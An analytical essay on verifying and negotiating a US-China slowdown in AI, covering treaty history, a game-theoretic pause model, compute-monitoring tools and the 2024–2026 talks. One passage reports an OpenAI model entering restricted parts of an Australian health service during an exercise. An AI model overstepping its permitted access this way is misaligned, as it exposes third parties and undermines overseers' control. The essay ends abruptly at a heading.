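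Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, in dockyards that spies and reporters could watch. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, so limits on air forces needed inspectors. Britain resisted inspectors partly because they would have discovered how low its military stocks were. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could count without the other's help. The 1987 missile treaty was an exception, and its inspections were designed to reveal as little as possible beyond what the treaty covered.

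A large data centre is hard to hide, but its chips can be switched from serving customers to training a forbidden model. An inspector checking how the chips are used may also see model weights, customers' data or military work. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a government that controls the press and keeps the relevant sites under its military. By that standard, Beijing would expose more political and military secrets than Washington, while American companies would have more valuable technology to lose.

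### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of such weapons, avoided this trade-off by leaving out inspections. It worked poorly, as Leitenberg (2014) told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The United States announced in 1969 that it was ending its own offensive programme. Britain then proposed a treaty that banned research and allowed on-site checks, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. At the end of 1971, a few months before the convention opened for signature, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme.

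The Soviet Union violated the convention from the day it took effect in March 1975. Its programme had 40 to 50 facilities, some run by a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. In October 1989 the director of one of the main laboratories defected to Britain. American and British officials pressed Moscow as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991 to end the programme, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed.

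Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons programme, but the officials in charge of it kept their jobs, and talks about access to the military laboratories failed in 1996. Three of these laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified. Russia has since gone back to denying that the offensive programme ever existed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

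Why Moscow cheated is still unclear. American intelligence had used a double agent to tell the Soviets, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. If Soviet leaders believed this, the breach looks like a product of the security dilemma. But Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception made no difference. If he is right, the case supports the view that a determined government will cheat whatever its rival does.

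The convention was unusually easy to sign without safeguards because the United States had already decided to give up the weapons. The Soviet Union's 14 years of cheating did not decide the Cold War, since its delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. A country might not be able to recover from a rival's secret project to build superintelligence.

The aftermath also shows that detecting cheating doesn't guarantee an effective response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank that has published sharp criticism of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Washington and London did complain repeatedly about the Soviet programme, but it continued.

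### The clock inside a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how quickly a government would need to discover cheating during a pause like Plan A's. The calculation starts with a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is what it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

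For this reason, a leader that stops stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. Let *G* be the gap in capability when the leader stops, *a* the monthly progress from the follower's own research, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If *a* and δ stay constant, the follower catches up in ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months. If diffusion at first contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

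Gan's full model adds growing compute and AI that speeds up research. In it, diffusion initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. Nobody has measured this share. Gan calculated it from the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time, both taken from the AI Futures Project.

During the pause both countries stop improving their models, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. The visible gap between their models stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner. The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own work. A leader that discovers cheating ten months after it begins is still ahead if the follower started cheating at the start of the pause, but not if it started at month 12, when catching up takes 8.61 months.

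To see whether governments would pay for enough monitoring, Gan assigns values to the outcomes. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control of the technology is worth another 4, which the two expect to share equally unless one advances alone and gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing the technology subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If both advance, each gets 1.0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race.

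Monitoring can deter cheating because discovery would lead to the mutual race. If *p* is the chance of discovery within the response window, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p*, which is no better than the pause once *p* reaches about 32%. Gan models discoveries as random events with a constant monthly rate. A rate of 0.0319 a month gives a 32% chance of discovery over a 12-month window. A shorter window needs a higher rate to give the same chance.

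In the example, each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. Monitoring costs each country 27 times the monthly rate of discovery, so the highest rate they will pay for is 1.5/27, or 0.0556 a month. At that rate, the chance of discovering cheating reaches 32% after 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the response window is shorter than this, at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating.

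| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | What is left of the gain of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last point when the two countries would agree to continue the pause. Even before then, a race between them remains a stable outcome, so monitoring makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

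The date depends heavily on the terms:

| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |

With matched safety research, the follower commits to doing as much as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe over a three-year pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the game raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to about 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and is willing to pay more for monitoring.

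A 74% increase in the cost of monitoring is enough to rule out a pause from the start. If the cost doubled, the countries would need a catch-up time of 13.79 months, and they have only 12. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets that inspectors might learn. If those secrets were worth three quarters as much as the inspections cost to run, Coe and Vaynman's trade-off would be enough to prevent the pause.

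### How far to trust the dates

These dates come from a scenario, and Gan does not present them as forecasts. The values assigned to survival and control are not based on evidence, and the cost of monitoring is also illustrative. The most robust result is that growing compute shortens the window. The month in which a pause fails could be much earlier or later.

The standard of deterrence is also low. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter a government that weighs average outcomes, as Gan's do, even though cheating would succeed 68% of the time. But an American president might want a 90% chance of catching a Chinese breakout in time. In the example, the highest rate the countries would pay for gives only about a 49% chance, even at the start of the pause.

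Gan's result also depends on what counts as a decisive advantage. The model assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower passes the frozen frontier. But in the example, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months of the planned pause, the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts, because its research is much faster once it restarts. If only the first to reach that level gains a decisive advantage, the follower has little reason to cheat in this example.

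In Roussel and colleagues' model, greater fear of catastrophe makes a pause more attractive. In Gan's model, it can also leave the leader without a credible threat to race if the follower cheats, and the pause depends on that threat. When Gan replaces the game's risks with those from the simulation, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and a kept pause 2.3%. A leader who caught the follower cheating at the start would rather keep waiting than join such a race, and the follower would know it. After about six months of safety research, a race looks survivable enough to make the threat credible, but the pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

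A pause is also harder to sustain when the rivals have less to fear. If full-speed development carried a 25% risk instead of the simulation's 75%, a pause would benefit each country less, and at the same monitoring cost it would fail almost immediately.

### Why near-equals have less time

A follower that depends on diffusion slows down as it approaches a paused leader, but one with plenty of compute doesn't because its own research continues at full strength. If diffusion supplied 41% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81%, its catch-up time would start at 7.6 months and the pause could hold only until month 2.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would buy at the example's price, though at half that price they could at least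 begin.

If the countries are also equal in capability, either moves ahead as soon as it cheats, so the outcome depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. The pause can hold until month 12.4 if a decisive lead is worth 12 months of full-speed progress, but it can't begin if six months' worth is enough.

A larger American lead would give Washington more time to respond to cheating, which is a better argument for it than the claim that Beijing would negotiate more seriously from behind. Halving diffusion, for example by protecting American research from theft, would lengthen the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. But a lead may also persuade both governments that the United States would probably win a race. If the American expected share of control rises from 50% to 60%, Beijing gains less from the pause and is more tempted to cheat, and the last month the pause can hold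 falls from 18.9 to 2.9. Plan A's open research gives Beijing a reason to sign, but it would narrow the lead that gives Washington time to react.

The United States could cheat too. In Gan's main example, China always has 12 months to respond to an American breakout. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the last month a pause can hold moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, more than three times 18.9 months. The 31.8 months in the table is partly a result of the example's 36-month pause, because after that point a cheat could not catch up before the scheduled restart. Extending Gan's curve to a longer pause suggests that, with monitoring at half the cost, the pause would hold until about the end of the third year. The governments would have to keep improving the terms or restart earlier than planned.

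The two countries could also stop adding compute. The catch-up time in the model would then no longer shrink as the pause went on, and it would be longer from the start. Even halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it from 12 months to 13.3. This favors Tom Davidson's proposal to restrict data-centre construction over Plan A's preference for letting data centres grow, although better methods would still reduce the compute that a secret project needs. Gan also assumes that a secret project benefits from all the growth in the follower's compute. If every new chip went to an inspected site, a secret project would have only the chips that inspectors had missed, and would catch up more slowly.

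### What inspectors could check in 2026

Governments can already find very large data centres without anyone's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the smallest site that satellites can practically detect at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, because sites of that size need conspicuous cooling equipment. This limit comes from a single study, whose detection software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed the few smaller ones in its sample. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

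These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out, though the larger ones would be hard to hide. At the speed assumed earlier for MIRI's 16-chip limit, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would pass that draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about three days, while the container would take nine or ten months. Satellites are therefore much better suited to an agreement that limits only the largest training runs.

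Using sales records, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that most of the rest can be traced too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) selects methods that the United States could introduce within about a year, under existing law, to check where exported chips go. These would help more with future sales than with chips already smuggled.

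Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they have to find out what its chips are doing. Cloud companies' billing records already show who used the chips, how many they used, and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work.

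The more precise tools are still at an early stage. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, described four kinds in August 2026:

- meters attached to a data centre's equipment, which record things like power use
- secure features inside the chips
- automatic re-running of a small sample of the declared work
- an AI inspector that reads confidential records, reports only whether anyone broke the rules and then erases its memory

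The institute considers none of them mature, and counts barely 50 people working on the subject worldwide.

Some verification prototypes exist or are under construction. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering firm's pilot, which re-runs declared work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing has a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its findings. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that records a digital fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors could later demand the original data and check that it matches the fingerprint. A demonstration model should cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

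Combining verification tools matters because each has gaps. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power meters alone are a weak check on hidden computing, but that re-running the declared work makes them much more useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks that can cover one another's gaps, and includes ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments.

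These tools are cheap to develop by the industry's standards. The Institute for Progress estimates that one advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for testing prototypes perhaps tens of millions. Time is the bigger constraint. Ansari reports that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began at the start of 2027, they would become common sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, in time for Plan A's pause in 2035 but not for the deal in 2029.

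Even excellent monitoring of data centres would miss much of the research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, too few for any known technique to find reliably. Scher lists 28 ways to check a research ban, many of which depend on people, such as whistleblower rewards, interviews and sting operations. A ban would be easier to enforce when scientists test whether an idea works at scale, because they still need large clusters for that. Military uses are harder still to monitor. *Verification for International AI Governance* is fairly optimistic about data centres but reports severe political obstacles to inspecting AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

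A halt is easier to verify than a slowdown, at least at known sites, because inspectors can confirm that chips have no power without learning what they were used for. To verify a slowdown, inspectors must tell permitted work from forbidden work, and the tools for that are the weakest. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that governments can often make up for missing technology with more access, such as physical inspections. But access also exposes secrets, so an early slowdown would have to overcome a harsher version of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off than a later one. Waiting is risky too. Ansari expects the most useful hardware to take about as long to develop and spread as a few companies will continue to dominate advanced chip-making, and after that it will be much harder to ensure that every new chip contains a meter.

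## The official talks, from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

Inspectors can't yet check much of what a slowdown would require, so an early agreement would depend heavily on how much the two governments trusted each other. Washington and Beijing have held official talks on AI, with long gaps, since May 2024. They have agreed to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons and to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but neither has agreed to limit anything it wants to build.

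### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold the talks when they met in California in November 2023, and officials gathered in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Tarun Chhabra, one of the two heads of the American delegation, later joined Anthropic and argued in the Senate for chip controls. The Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side, with support from the agencies for science, economic planning, industry and the internet.

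In Geopolitechs' reading, Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing the dangers of AI, while Beijing treated the talks as another way to steady the relationship, as climate talks had once been. The public accounts fit this reading. The Chinese text on gov.cn called the exchange "in-depth, professional and constructive" and named the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. Chinese officials also protested against American restrictions on their AI industry, and the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI.

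The meeting produced no joint statement or concrete decision, and nobody had expected one (China-US Focus, 2024). In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the failure partly on a mismatch between political and technical delegates. They want both governments to send senior officials along with people who understand the models. The two sides held no second round while Biden was in office.

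Biden and Xi made a more substantive statement in Lima in November 2024, when they said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their published summaries. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and American officials had urged China to match it, so only China changed its position. It did so four months after suspending talks on nuclear arms over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

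No outsider can check whether either military keeps the commitment. The commitment also covers only the decision itself. If warning software mistakenly shows incoming missiles and a president has six minutes to respond, he still controls the decision, but the false alarm could determine what he decides. The two governments haven't defined how much of the warning system AI may run.

### Beijing, May 2026

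Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 reopened the official channel. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman announcing that the two presidents had agreed to talks between their governments. He gave no date, agenda or list of participants.

Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found "a mutually useful ambiguity" in which Washington advertised deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported that nobody had signed anything on AI and that the Nvidia chips Washington had licensed for sale to China still weren't being delivered.

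American officials hoped to hold at least one round of talks devoted to AI before Xi came to Washington in September. They most wanted a working group of officials with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that, after many delays, the two governments fitted AI into their trade talks instead.

### Washington, September 2026

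Those talks opened on 20 September at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Bessent proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a way to communicate, not a treaty. The Chinese negotiator Li Chenggang called the talks "not bad", but Beijing's summary left out the American proposal.

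China's commerce ministry called this meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Beijing had also called the Geneva meeting the first of an intergovernmental dialogue. In effect, the two governments had started again, with finance and trade officials replacing diplomats and security staff.

Beijing accepted the idea within a week. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for SI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the same two items but calls the first the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". The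 two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Beijing's text uses "AI" throughout. The word itself matters little, but the two governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed to call the technology.

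The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks so far. But by mid-November, the governments had not publicly explained who would staff it, what counts as an incident or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

A recent case shows how hard it will be to set the threshold. In June 2026, during a training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, it is unclear whether Washington would have owed Beijing a warning. The model did no known damage, but it entered a foreign government's computers without permission, which looks like spying from the outside. Washington also could have shared only what it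 knew, and Australia's own government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026). Unless companies have to report such incidents quickly at home, warnings between governments will be slow too.

The government that receives an alert also has to believe it. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that a country could misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as deliberate escalation, and the channel exists to prevent such mistakes. However, a government that had ordered an attack could use the same channel to blame a runaway model. An honest government would therefore need to offer evidence, such as logs of what the model did, but the logs might reveal how the system works, which is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between proof and secrecy.

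### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the new dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had not listed either topic.

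Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, with trade, Iran and Taiwan also among their concerns. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article presents this as Xi's own view, reports no agreement on AI and doesn't mention military decisions.

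The claim that there was an agreement comes from Bessent, who told CNBC about it the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him describing two different commitments. He said that the presidents agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but also that SI shouldn't act on its own in "major military actions". The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" of the 2024 statement, because an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute is involved but may not be in control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

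Both accounts could be true. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, and Chinese officials may have seen no reason to publicise it. But Washington can't hold Beijing to a statement that Beijing hasn't published, whereas in 2024 both governments published their statements.

The two governments may not have held any session of the new dialogue. As of 17 November they had not announced a date for the one due that month, and neither appears to have reported a session since. They could argue that the presidents' conversation counted as the "exchange" they had promised, but it lasted an hour and also covered trade and Iran, which left little time to compare methods for testing models.

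### Costly signals

The political scientist Andrew Kydd explained in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) how a government can learn to trust a rival whose intentions it cannot see. Some states would keep an agreement as long as the other side did, and some would exploit it. Both kinds gain from looking trustworthy, so a government can't tell them apart by what they say. It can learn more from a costly signal, which is an act that a state with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating. The possible loss must also be small enough for an honest state to risk before it knows whether its rival is honest.

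*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi greeted Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The gesture shows that Xi values the relationship, but a leader who planned to exploit it would value it too. However much effort a gesture takes, it is evidence of good faith only if it would be harder for a leader who planned to cheat.

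Suppose Washington starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Beijing would keep a deal. An honest Beijing would certainly take a particular step, and a dishonest one would take it with probability *s*. If Beijing takes the step, Washington should put the chance that it is honest at 1/(1 + *s*). That is only 53% if *s* is 0.9, but 91% if *s* is 0.1. In the assurance game where being left behind was a disaster, a country had to be 87.5% sure of its rival before it held back. One step could provide that much confidence only if a dishonest government would take it less than one time in seven. If *s* were 0.9, Washington would need to see 19 steps, even if each one was independent evidence.

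The steps so far look much more like the first kind:

| Step | Would a government acting in bad faith have done the same? | A version that would be harder to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva meeting, May 2024 | Yes. It could find out what its rival knew and promise nothing. | Bringing unpublished test results that showed a dangerous flaw in its own models |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Yes. It doesn't want software to start a nuclear war either, and nobody can check. | Showing the other side's officers which steps in its warning and launch systems are automated |
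| Agreement to talk, May 2026 | Yes. It could delay the talks for as long as it liked. | Naming a date and sending officials with authority to negotiate |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Yes. It could decide later what to report. | Warning its rival promptly about an embarrassing failure, with evidence |
| Military understanding, November 2026 | Yes. Only one of the two governments has described it. | Publishing a shared text that names the weapons and decisions it covers |

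These steps fail the test, but that is not evidence of bad faith, because an honest government would have taken them too. Unlike the other steps, the incident channel could provide better evidence of good faith through its use than it did through its creation. A government that reported a failure at its own laboratory would reveal something about its capabilities and give its rival a grievance, which a government that intended to cheat would rather avoid.

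More convincing signals would involve the technology itself. Beijing could open one large data centre to inspection without waiting for a treaty, or Washington could adopt Kokotajlo's cap on the compute that American companies use for research. Either step would set back a government that meant to race more than one that hoped to stop. But each would put an honest government at some risk if its rival gave nothing in return, and neither president has shown any interest in going first.

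### Chips, copying and global rules

Before the September summit, Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, ruled out discussing export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. Stanciuc identifies these controls as the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. An essay on China-US Focus argues that Washington can't expect trust if it talks about AI safety while suppressing China's AI industry. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports a related warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account tied to China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China.

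Thorbecke wants to keep safety out of any package deal, and MacCarthy and Schonander would also leave chips off the agenda. If Washington makes concessions to get cooperation on a danger that both countries face, Beijing has an incentive to pretend that it doesn't mind the danger, which is a good reason to keep the issues separate. Separate talks work for a hotline, which requires little of either side. But a verified slowdown would mainly limit compute, and export controls already limit only China's compute. Negotiators couldn't agree on how much compute each country may use without also discussing how much each may buy.

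Washington has been less strict about keeping other economic grievances out of the talks. When the governments were planning their talks in July, Asia Times (2026) reported that protecting intellectual property would be high on the agenda. Before Trump's trip to Beijing, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). If American officials believe this, they will worry that exchanging methods for testing models would give away more of that technology. Chinese officials can ask why the talks can include the American complaint about copying but not their own about chips.

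The AI talks also depend on the trade talks they are part of. The tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and the governments haven't finished their deal on tariff cuts. If the truce collapsed, the same officials would have to keep the AI dialogue going during a trade war.

The Commerce Department issued its new rule on chips and overseas rentals on 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. Analysts told CNA that the new curbs would test the détente (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). Bessent saw no conflict, saying the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". He also wanted American laboratories to keep their lead, which he considered the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

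In Kydd's terms, Beijing can learn little from the new rule about whether Washington would keep a deal. A government that meant to cheat would want a lead, but one that meant to honour the deal might want one too, for the reasons Amodei gives. Still, Beijing is unlikely to interpret the rule so neutrally, and American concessions haven't earned much goodwill. Bessent said few H200 chips had gone to China because of a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies trying to build their own supply.

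The presidents also disagree publicly about rules. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the September summit and Trump resisted curbs. They repeated the exchange in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Even Bessent, who proposed the incident channel, had said earlier in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez's *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026).

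Xi's call for global rules is weak evidence that China wants an agreement. Such rules would constrain the country that is ahead more than the one behind, so China would ask for them even if it intended to cheat, and the published Chinese texts contain no offer to limit Chinese AI or admit inspectors. Trump's refusal is stronger evidence that he sees a race than that he would break an agreement he had signed. Each government also suspects the other's motives for talking. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times thought Washington had asked for the dialogue because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

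### First steps or substitutes

Supporters of small steps have a precedent in the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use it as a model for a standing dialogue on AI. They find that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both governments see some practical or strategic value in them. So far the official AI talks have had no regular schedule and a very broad remit, the "risks and benefits" of AI.

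The maritime talks give sceptics some evidence too. Beijing cancelled them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They didn't resume until April 2024, although the two militaries particularly needed them during that period. A quarter of a century of meetings also didn't lead either navy to accept a limit on its ships.

If small steps lead to an agreement on AI, they will probably do so through testing. Governments can't limit dangerous capabilities until they agree which ones are dangerous and how to measure them, so officials who compared tests would be preparing part of a slowdown even if they never mentioned one. Chan has suggested that they begin with technical information that isn't sensitive. Scholars at Tsinghua CISS would start with misuse by criminals and terrorists, which neither government wants. The incident channel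 is less likely to lead to an agreement, because it makes accidents in a race less likely without giving anyone a reason to end the race.

The record since May 2026 fits the less hopeful reading better. In May the presidents promised talks, and in September they promised a meeting in November, which seems not to have happened. American aims also shrank, from a working group with power to negotiate to one item in a trade discussion. A president asked what he is doing about superintelligence can now mention a dialogue and a hotline, which may relieve some of the pressure to do more.

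But it is hard to name a bigger agreement that the hotline displaced in 2026, because Trump was rejecting curbs, Washington wouldn't discuss chips, and Beijing hadn't offered inspections. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the September results had some value because they shift work from the two leaders to their officials (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, republished by ABC News, 2026). That shift would matter most if one of the leaders left office or lost interest.

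Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The case for small steps would be stronger if they published either a date for technical staff to meet or a list of incidents that require an alert, and weaker if they only promised for a third time to hold talks.

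## What Beijing wants, and the scientists who talk across the divide

The 2026 summits did not settle what Beijing would want in return for slowing AI down. Chinese plans, speeches and spending suggest that the leadership wants four things: AI in use throughout the economy, companies that can match the best American ones, a stronger military, and no threat to the Communist Party's hold on power. An agreement would affect each of these aims differently.

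### Four aims

Adoption has by far the most policy behind it. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the five-year plan China published in March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and has a full chapter on computing power. The State Council also wants smart devices and AI agents to reach 90% adoption by 2030. VandeHei takes this target to mean 90% of the economy, which would be harder to reach.

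The motive is largely domestic. China's population has fallen for four years in a row, it has nearly as many people over 60 as the United States has people, and youth unemployment is 19%. A cap on the largest training runs would do little harm to this programme at first, because existing models can already do much of the work. But the programme partly overlaps with frontier research. Cowhig (2026) points out in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* that the "AI Plus" plan also covers automated research and engineering. The main target of the restrictions in both draft agreements is AI that automates AI research.

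Official texts are vaguer about the frontier. Transformer quotes the five-year plan's promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which doesn't commit the government to any particular method or date. Chinese state spending is easier to see. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes state investment in companies from chipmakers to AI start-ups, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan for the industry. Much of this spending would also make sense if China only wanted its own supply of chips and good models for its factories.

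Public documents reveal least about China's military use of AI. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, and its armed forces have experimented with AI since. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of essays from Tsinghua CISS. In it, Sun Chenghao recommends that the two governments build on principles they already share and not rush into military talks. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that AI might even have benefits there. If officials share his view, Beijing would probably resist any agreement that let foreigners examine its weapons, but might accept one that covered only civilian data centres.

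The fear of losing political control is the most openly expressed. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six dangers of AI in the internet regulator's journal, putting threats to "political security, institutional security, and ideological security" first (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He warned that "hostile forces" could use AI to spread rumours cheaply and in bulk. He also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as evidence of a leap in hacking ability, though he didn't accuse anyone of using them against China.

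The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the confusion because it means both safety and security. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be worried about a system that escapes its makers' control, a foreign hacker or a critic of the Party. Beijing can sincerely support "AI safety" and still mean mostly censorship. The two concerns overlap, since a party that wants to control what its citizens read has good reason to dislike AI that nobody controls. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that if Beijing doubted it could keep frontier models obedient, it might settle for good-enough AI in industry and the military and try to stop the United States from turning better models into power. A slowdown would suit that strategy.

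### What a deal would have to offer

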